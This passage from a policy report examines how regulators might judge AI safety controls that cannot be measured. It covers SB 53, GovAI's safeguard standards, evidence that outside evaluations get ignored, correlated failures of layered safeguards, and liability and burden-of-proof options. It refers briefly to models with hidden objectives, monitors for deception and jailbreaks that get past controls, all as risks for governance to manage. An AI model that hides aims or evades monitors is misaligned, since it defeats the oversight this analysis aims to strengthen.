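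The red rating for SB 53 depends on reading the law as requiring developers to show that their models have no hidden objectives. The law contains no such requirement. It tells developers to assess and manage the risk that a model escapes their control, which they can do without proving the risk is absent. On this narrower reading, SB 53 would deserve the same colour as Article 55.

Seth and Sankarapu mistakenly describe SB 53 as having no civil penalties. They also count four red rows in their table, which has three, apparently because they counted SB 1047 twice.

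They recoded the five most debatable amber rows to test their conclusion, and it held. This offers limited reassurance, because an instrument fails their definition if it includes even one claim that outsiders can't check, and almost any rule that covers hidden objectives will include one. The inventory is therefore good evidence that evaluators lack the access needed to check the most ambitious claims, but its colours are a poor guide to which laws are better.

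### Proposals for a shared yardstick

Even with full access, an evaluator would need a standard to apply. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* starts from the problem that nobody has agreed how to judge whether these controls are effective or how they compare between models. Its seven recommendations are that developers should:

- report results on shared benchmarks, separately for each kind of biological risk, together with how often the controls block harmless requests
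- report in a standard form how easily people can get past the controls and how the model performs when they do
- judge whether the controls are adequate for each major version of the service, since the same model may have different controls on different platforms
- specify how the controls should get stronger as the model becomes more helpful for biological misuse
- report how they reassess the controls after new findings
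- give vetted researchers access to abilities that the controls would otherwise block
- add other oversight for those researchers if their controls are weaker.

Several of these would fix gaps described in earlier sections. The first would call for false-alarm rates, which OpenAI didn't give for its misuse monitor, and the third would reveal any version of a service where a monitor doesn't run. Requiring developers to test how a model performs after a jailbreak would show which jailbreaks produce useful instructions and which produce nonsense.

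A shared benchmark would become less informative if developers trained for it. GovAI also acknowledges that current evaluations concentrate on the model and neglect other measures, such as access controls and monitoring after release. It sketches a way to combine results for all of these into "safeguard levels", which a regulator could use to judge whether a service is adequately protected against a particular kind of attacker. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard is easier to apply because it only sets a minimum, but GovAI's levels would come closer to showing how much protection is enough. Someone would still have to decide how each result counts towards a level.

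*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) examines how California could make its law, SB 53, work. It was published by the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute. According to the paper, governments may lock in ineffective rules if they act too early, but may leave people unprotected if they wait for evidence. It explains that under SB 53, companies are trusted to design their own controls and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims.

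The Carnegie report takes a more favourable view of the law than ARI, which argues that verification is missing. The legal text supports ARI's view of the law as it stands. It requires state officials to review incident reports and lets the Attorney General sue, but it sets up no inspections and doesn't require an outside test of any control. The Carnegie report is more persuasive about what the law could become. It acknowledges that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure companies report enough about serious incidents. It also says the state must decide early how detailed frameworks should be, because that choice will shape how California manages these risks for years.

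### What happens after an outsider finds a problem

Access and standards will achieve little if companies don't act on the results. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) examines how companies and governments have responded to outside evaluations. Casper and three co-authors collected 449 reports from government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations, dating from March 2023 to August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings, 211 of which identified possible safety hazards in particular models or companies. Casper and his colleagues used the developers' own safety frameworks to decide what counted as a hazard.

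Of the 211 findings, 179 met the team's criteria for a significant risk. For 154 of those 179, or 86%, the team found no public record of a specific and proportionate response from the company. To count, a response had to be a concrete measure, such as a change to the model or a new control, that the company explicitly linked to the finding. The team found some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 findings, and only one case involved binding action.

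The Belfer Center's figure of 86% measures what outsiders can confirm, not how many problems companies ignored. A company may fix a weakness without announcing it, particularly if an announcement would help attackers, or may credit the improvement to its own staff. The public can't easily tell an unannounced fix from no fix unless the evaluator can test the model again.

SB 53 requires companies to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model, but it doesn't require companies to respond to the evaluators' findings. The RAISE Act has the same gap, although New York's new office could try to close it with a reporting rule.

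## What should governance do with controls that cannot be measured?

Companies will keep releasing models before anyone has measured how much harm each control prevents. They already rely on constitutional training and on monitors that look for deception, and regulators have to decide how much weight to give these controls.

Risk credit is how much a control lowers a risk estimate. A regulator can require a control without giving it any credit. For example, cars must have airbags, but drivers who have them must still obey the speed limit.

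Suppose a company wants to release an agent trained on a constitution, and nobody has measured how much real harm the training prevents. A regulator could respond in any of the seven ways shown in the table, or combine several of them.

| Option | What the regulator might decide |
|---|---|
| No credit | The agent must be safe enough even if the training does nothing |
| Limited credit | The company may assume that the training halves the risk, at most |
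| Good process | The company must follow set steps when it designs, tests and reviews the training |
| A restated claim | The company must replace "the agent has good values" with a prediction that a test could refute |
| Limits on the system | Only 1,000 approved customers may use the agent |
| Liability or insurance | The company must pay for any harm the agent does, and insure itself |
| A requirement that expires | The company must use the training for two years, after which the rule lapses unless new evidence supports it |

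### Assume the control does nothing

Aircraft designers already work under a rule like this. *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, tells them to assume that any single part may fail during a flight, however unlikely that is. The failure must not cause a catastrophe, so even a very reliable part needs a backup.

Under the same rule, the company with the agent would have to show that its sandbox and other controls would keep harm acceptably rare even if the training had no effect. The regulator wouldn't have to settle whether the model has good values. If the training does work, the agent will be safer than estimated.

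But a company may stop paying for a control that earns it no credit. Suppose an agent would otherwise do $100 million of damage a year, and a control is equally likely to prevent 80% of that damage or none of it. On average the control prevents $40 million of damage a year, so dropping it to save $5 million would be a mistake. The regulator can prevent this by requiring the control without giving credit for it.

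The problem is more serious if the company has no other control that is strong enough, because giving no credit then means it can't release the agent. That is reasonable if the agent could cause a catastrophe, but too strict if it could only do minor damage. The FAA makes a similar distinction and allows minor failures to be fairly common.

### How doubt limits credit

A regulator could instead give credit that reflects how likely the control is to work. Let $q$ be the probability that the control does nothing, and $r$ the share of the risk that remains if it works. The expected share of the risk that remains is:

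$$q + (1-q)\,r$$

If $q$ is 50%, at least half the expected risk remains, even if the control would otherwise be perfect. In general, a control can't cut expected risk by more than a factor of $1/q$.

| Chance that the control does nothing | Reduction if it otherwise stops 90% of harm | Reduction if it otherwise stops 99% of harm | Largest possible reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8-fold | 1.98-fold | 2-fold |
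| 20% | 3.6-fold | 4.8-fold | 5-fold |
| 10% | 5.3-fold | 9.2-fold | 10-fold |
| 1% | 9.2-fold | 50-fold | 100-fold |

A developer whose control is in the first row gains almost no credit by improving it from 90% to 99%. Research that reduced the chance of the control being useless from 50% to 10% would earn far more. The research might instead show that the control is useless, which the developer also needs to know.

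The formula assumes that the control can't make matters worse. A control that might, as the heart drugs in the first section did, deserves less credit.

Limited credit requires a value for $q$, but no test supplies one, and a company that wants to release its model has a reason to choose a low figure. A regulator could therefore set a default, such as at least a 50% chance that an unmeasured control does nothing, and accept a lower figure only if the company provides evidence. The default would be arbitrary, but it would be public and the same for every company.

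### Layers that fail together

Companies often respond to doubts about one control by adding others. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give an example of how much this could help. If ten safety techniques each fail 10% of the time and fail independently, all ten fail together once in 10 billion times. But if they always fail under the same conditions, they fail together 10% of the time, so using all ten is no safer than using one.

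Most real combinations probably lie between these extremes. Suppose two layers each fail 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, both fail 1% of the time. Now suppose a fifth of each layer's failures have a common cause, such as a language that neither layer handles. Both layers then fail from the common cause 2% of the time, and each fails for its own reasons 8% of the time. The chance that both fail is:

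$$0.02 + 0.08\times 0.08 = 0.0264$$

The two layers would fail together about 2.6% of the time, more than twice the rate for independent layers. A third layer with the same weakness would lower the rate only to 2.05%, and ten such layers would still fail together 2% of the time.

A mediocre layer with different weaknesses can therefore prevent more failures than a good one that fails in the same cases as the rest. If the first layer fails 10% of the time, adding an independent layer that fails 20% of the time lowers the combined failure rate to 2%. Adding a layer that fails only 5% of the time, but always in cases where the first also fails, lowers it to 5%.

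Dung and Mai checked seven alignment techniques against seven general reasons they might fail, such as a sudden jump in AI capabilities. They tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of these weaknesses. Their analysis was theoretical, so it doesn't show how often real controls fail together.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, measured this for seven controls on two small, older language models. They use a general formula for two layers that fail at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between their failures on the same inputs:

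$$P(\text{both fail}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

With two layers that each fail 10% of the time, a correlation of 0.5 raises the joint failure rate from 1% to 5.5%.

The seven controls didn't fail independently, partly because some harmful requests were more likely to get past any of them. When Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated the failure rate of the whole system from separate tests of its layers, the estimate was too low in every comparison precise enough to tell. The same method gave a refusal rate of 60% for harmless requests, but the measured rate was 83%. A developer who wants credit for several layers should therefore test them together.

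Under an FAA rule, several failures count as a single failure unless the designer shows that they are independent. An AI regulator could similarly count a filter and a monitor trained on the same examples as one layer until the developer shows that they fail on different inputs.

### What 76 experts thought

Without measurements, regulators often have to ask experts how well a control works. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 76 specialists in AI safety and in the areas where AI might do damage. They rated how far they agreed that each of 27 measures would effectively reduce four kinds of risk. The table gives some results for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

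| Measure | Experts who agreed that it would reduce the risk |
|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 91% |
| Independent audits before release | 87% |
| Filtering inputs and outputs | 84% |
| Restricting capabilities | 75% |
| Unlearning | 50% |
| Training for harmlessness | 46% |

The two measures at the top of the table help people find out what is going wrong but don't stop harm directly, so the experts had most confidence in measures that produce evidence. Their low opinion of unlearning fits the results of later experiments, which this report has already described.

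These percentages measure agreement among experts. If 84% of them think filtering would reduce a risk, that doesn't mean filtering would reduce the risk by 84% or has an 84% chance of working. The survey therefore doesn't provide a value for $q$. With only 76 respondents, the difference between 84% and 87% means little.

The survey's instructions probably made the measures look better than they would be in practice. Uuk and colleagues asked the experts to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that competent regulators oversaw it. A regulator deciding whether to trust a particular company's filter can't assume any of this. Only 8% of the experts worked in industry, so few of the answers came from the people who build these controls. Uuk and colleagues call for empirical evidence on whether the measures work.

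### Trust a good process

Aviation authorities rely on good development practice for software because the failure rates they want are too low to confirm by testing. The FAA accepts this approach for systems too complex to test exhaustively, and expects more rigour where a failure would do more damage. Developers must, for example, write down what the software has to do, trace each requirement into the code and test the result.

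According to Rushby's *Explaining Certification*, the software guideline DO-178C has 71 objectives, and more of them apply when a failure would be more dangerous. Sixty-nine apply where dangerous failures should happen less than once in 10 million hours, and 62 apply at the next level down, where the allowed failure rate is 100 times higher. It isn't obvious why seven more objectives should make software 100 times as reliable.

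Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, suggests an answer. Careful development makes it more likely that the software has no dangerous fault at all, and software without a fault never fails. The probability of failure therefore has two parts:

$$P(\text{fails}) \le P(\text{has a fault}) \times P(\text{fails} \mid \text{has a fault})$$

Nuclear regulators give no credit for careful development. They assume that the software has a fault, and typically ask for tests showing that the chance of it causing a failure is below one in 1,000. By the rule of three, this takes about 3,000 tests without a failure. If they accepted that careful development leaves only a 10% chance of a fault, 300 such tests would support the same overall figure. Aviation regulators instead assume that faulty software will fail, and rely on the development process to prevent faults.

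In 2011, Rushby wrote that nobody had blamed a passenger crash on a software error. The guideline may not be the only reason. Investigators study every accident, a few experienced companies build most of the systems, and aircraft designs change slowly. Based on incidents that fell short of a crash, Rushby estimates that the most demanding level of the process may leave about a one in 10,000 chance of a fault. That is impressive, but far higher than the one in a billion that the safety target would suggest if the process alone had to meet it.

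In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway are more sceptical. They argue that little is known about whether software safety standards work, because careful developers might have built safe systems without them. A standard that worked for older systems may also fail for newer, more complex ones.

The Boeing 737 MAX went through an approved process despite a dangerous assumption about its pilots. Its software pushed the nose down automatically in certain conditions, and Boeing expected pilots to cope if the software malfunctioned. Two crashes killed 346 people. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), federal guidelines were based on the assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds. One of Boeing's own test pilots had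 taken more than ten seconds in a simulator, and Boeing withheld this from the regulator. In effect, the pilots' reactions received full credit as a safety control without good evidence.

The FAA doesn't consider it feasible to calculate the probability of crew errors. Under its guidance, designers should consult pilots and other specialists, and confirm their judgement with simulator or flight tests in complex situations. Designers may assume that the crew will respond correctly to a warning if the crew can recognise it and the response doesn't overload them.

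AI is harder to fit into this system than ordinary software. EASA (2026), the EU's aviation safety agency, points out that developers may be unable to write requirements that fully describe a trained model's behaviour. It wants the amount of evidence to depend on the risk and on how much people rely on the system. If someone fully and independently checks an AI tool's output, the tool may need no approval. By the same reasoning, an agent that writes code for engineers to check would need less evidence than one that runs its code unsupervised.

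A process rule is most useful to an AI regulator if following it produces evidence that someone can check. A company with a useless monitor can easily hold a review meeting and file the minutes. It would have more trouble hiding that the monitor doesn't work if a rule required it to plant 100 known cases of misuse every month and report how many the monitor caught.

### Make the developer restate the claim

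The law could require companies to follow Herley's remedy for unfalsifiable claims, which is to state the conditions under which a control should make a visible difference. A company that says its agent "has good values" would have to predict, for example, that the agent will damage an outside system in fewer than one in 10,000 tasks of a stated kind. Making such a prediction takes little effort and gives auditors something to check.

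Vague promises are common in safety standards too. Graydon and Holloway cite a standard for car electronics that offers guidance to "help avoid" certain risks. The standard doesn't specify how much risk should remain, so no evidence could show that it had failed.

A company could respond by choosing a claim that is easy to test but has little to do with the danger. For example, it might replace a claim about the agent's values with one about its answers to 500 published dilemmas. The regulator should also ask for an argument that connects the new claim to real harm, and give credit only for the part that the evidence supports. If the company still believes that its agent has no hidden aims, it can say so, but that belief shouldn't lower the risk estimate.

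### Limit the system instead

If a company can't show that its agent behaves well, it can restrict what the agent can do or who may use it. Such limits are often much easier to check than the agent's motives. For example, an auditor can count the customers and test whether the agent can make payments.

A company can also delay building a more capable model. Anthropic postponed training its next model in November 2026 and asked for mandatory checks on AI, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?*

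Limits can have serious drawbacks, however. Dung and Mai point out that the world could avoid many dangers by building only AI systems as weak as those of 2010, but that too many people would refuse to give up the benefits of stronger systems. A limit on one company may also send its customers to a competitor with weaker controls.

A company can make the limits less burdensome by lifting them gradually. In *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) proposes releasing the most dangerous systems in stages. Release would start in a small, tightly controlled setting and expand only after evidence of safety at each stage.

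Evidence from a small stage may not justify a much larger one. If 1,000 customers each give an agent 100 tasks and nothing goes wrong, the rule of three puts the failure rate at no more than about 3 in 100,000 tasks. If a million customers then each give it 100 tasks, there could still be 3,000 failures. Expanding tenfold at a time would limit the damage from a failure that was too rare to appear earlier, unless that failure is catastrophic.

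### Make the company pay

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its system does, whether or not the company was careless. The regulator then doesn't need to know which controls work. The company knows more about its system than the regulator does, and it has a reason to spend money on controls that prevent damage and to drop the rest. An insurer could strengthen that incentive by charging more when the evidence that the controls work is poor.

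This works badly for catastrophes, because no company can pay for damage greater than its assets and insurance. If an accident would cost $1 trillion and the company could pay only $100 billion, it would bear a tenth of the loss and might take far too little care. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic has warned investors a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover.

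Insurers also have to estimate the risk before they can price it, and some would rather avoid it. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reported in July that insurers seemed to be preparing to exclude AI risks from their policies. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four government measures to help build an American market for AI insurance.

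Liability is more promising for smaller and more frequent harms, such as agents that delete customers' data. Insurers could learn from claims which controls reduce losses, as they do with cars. For rarer dangers, Kasirzadeh suggests linking a company's financial obligations to how accurately it classifies the risk of its models. A company that understated the danger could then have to pay before anyone was hurt, but only if someone else could discover the mistake.

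### Require it until a set date

A regulator may want to require a control that is cheap and plausible, even though nobody can yet show that it works. Herley argued that such a rule risks becoming permanent, because no later evidence will count against it. If the rule has an expiry date, it lapses unless someone makes a case for keeping it.

Aviation uses time limits for a related problem, failures that nobody notices when they happen. One method the FAA accepts is to multiply the failure rate by how long a failure could go unnoticed, and keep the result at or below one in 1,000. If a monitor silently stopped working once every 1,000 days on average, a company following this method would have to check it every day. An expiry date similarly limits how long a useless rule can go unnoticed.

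But a date alone produces no evidence. After two years, the regulator might know no more than it did at the start, and might either renew the rule out of habit or drop a control that was working.

To prevent this, the rule should include a plan for learning whether the control works. Graydon and Holloway say that anyone who relies on an untested safety standard is running an experiment. Unless people collect the right data, the experiment is unplanned and probably won't show whether the standard works. A temporary rule on constitutional training might require each developer to train a small comparison model without it and run both models through the same tests. The regulator would announce beforehand how large a difference in test results would justify renewing the rule.

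Two years of data may not show whether a control against very rare harms works. The regulator would then have to decide by what the control costs and how much useful work it blocks. It could reasonably renew a cheap control that might help and blocks little work, but one that is expensive or blocks a lot should need better support each time it comes up for renewal.

### Two ways to reward the wrong controls

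If regulators give credit only for what companies can measure, companies will concentrate on the controls that are easiest to measure. Suppose a company could spend $10 million either on raising its refusal rate on a public benchmark from 97% to 99% or on studying whether its model has hidden aims. Only the benchmark result would earn credit, so the company would probably choose the benchmark work, even if the research would prevent more harm.

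The opposite policy, accepting controls without evidence, lets any company claim safety by writing a constitution and saying that its model follows it. A company that spends heavily on making the training work gets the same credit as one that doesn't, and may lose business because its costs are higher. Useless requirements may also accumulate, as Herley warned, and take time away from finding real faults.

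A regulator can reduce both dangers by funding research into controls that are hard to measure, or requiring companies to do some, without letting anyone count unfinished research as a reduction in risk. Good research would still be worth doing, but a company couldn't justify a release just by having a research project under way.

### Who has to prove what?

All these options depend on what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. *Affirmative safety* (2024) proposes requiring developers to show that their activities keep certain risks below limits set by a regulator. One illustrative limit is a 1 in 100,000 risk that AI-enabled biological weapons become a major threat to global security. Developers could use evidence about the model's behaviour, internals and training, and about their own security and emergency plans.

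Designers of American nuclear reactors must also show that they expect damage to the core less than once in 10,000 years. They can calculate much of this risk from the known failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts. But an AI developer has no such figures for the parts of a model, and tests can't establish very low failure rates. A regulator that strictly enforced a limit of 1 in 100,000 might in effect ban the most capable models.

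Supporters of the proposal could reply that a company shouldn't impose a risk on the public if it can't show that the risk is small. But a strict demand for proof can produce documents that only look like proof. Rushby mentions a British military Nimrod aircraft that crashed in 2006. An independent review found that its safety case was worthless.

Other researchers worry about demanding proof from regulators. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that governments will neglect some risks if they need very strong evidence before acting. They note that people used calls for "evidence-based policy" to delay action on tobacco in the 1960s and on fossil fuels in the 1980s. Hiscott (2025), in *Smokescreen*, quotes S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco: "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction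 and delay".

Casper and colleagues still want policy to rest on evidence. They think the first aim of regulation should be to produce it, and they list 15 goals that would help. Hiscott recommends similar measures, such as registering models and reporting how companies reduce risks, and compares them with nutrition labels, which burden food companies less than a ban on an ingredient.

Others fear precaution without evidence. According to Hiscott, they think early restrictions are often unscientific and too severe, and could block the benefits of AI. They have a point, because unnecessary restrictions also do harm. A filter might stop a hospital from defending its network, or a delay might hold back a model that would have found a useful drug, though the people harmed are harder to identify. Rules that only require information are less likely to do such harm, but enough of them can still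 become a burden.

Part of this dispute comes from confusing two claims. Casper and colleagues object to requiring strong proof that a risk deserves attention, whereas *Affirmative safety* requires strong proof that a developer has made the risk acceptable. A government can consistently hold both positions, acting on early signs of danger while refusing to accept an untested control as the solution. It would be inconsistent to dismiss a danger for lack of proof and then approve a risky model because of an unproven control.

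The remaining disagreement is about how bad each kind of mistake is. The regulator in an earlier example thought releasing an unsafe model was 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and so should delay any model with more than about a 1% chance of being unsafe. A regulator who thinks the two mistakes are equally bad should release any model that is more likely to be safe than not. These two regulators could agree on all the evidence and still make opposite decisions about a model with a 10% chance of being unsafe.

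Much of the evidence will come from the companies, whoever has to prove the case. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of the evidence that public comments bring to American regulators, warns of "information capture", in which companies gain control over a regulator's decisions through the volume and technical complexity of what they submit. A regulator that puts the burden of proof on developers therefore also needs staff who can check the proof and money to run its own tests.
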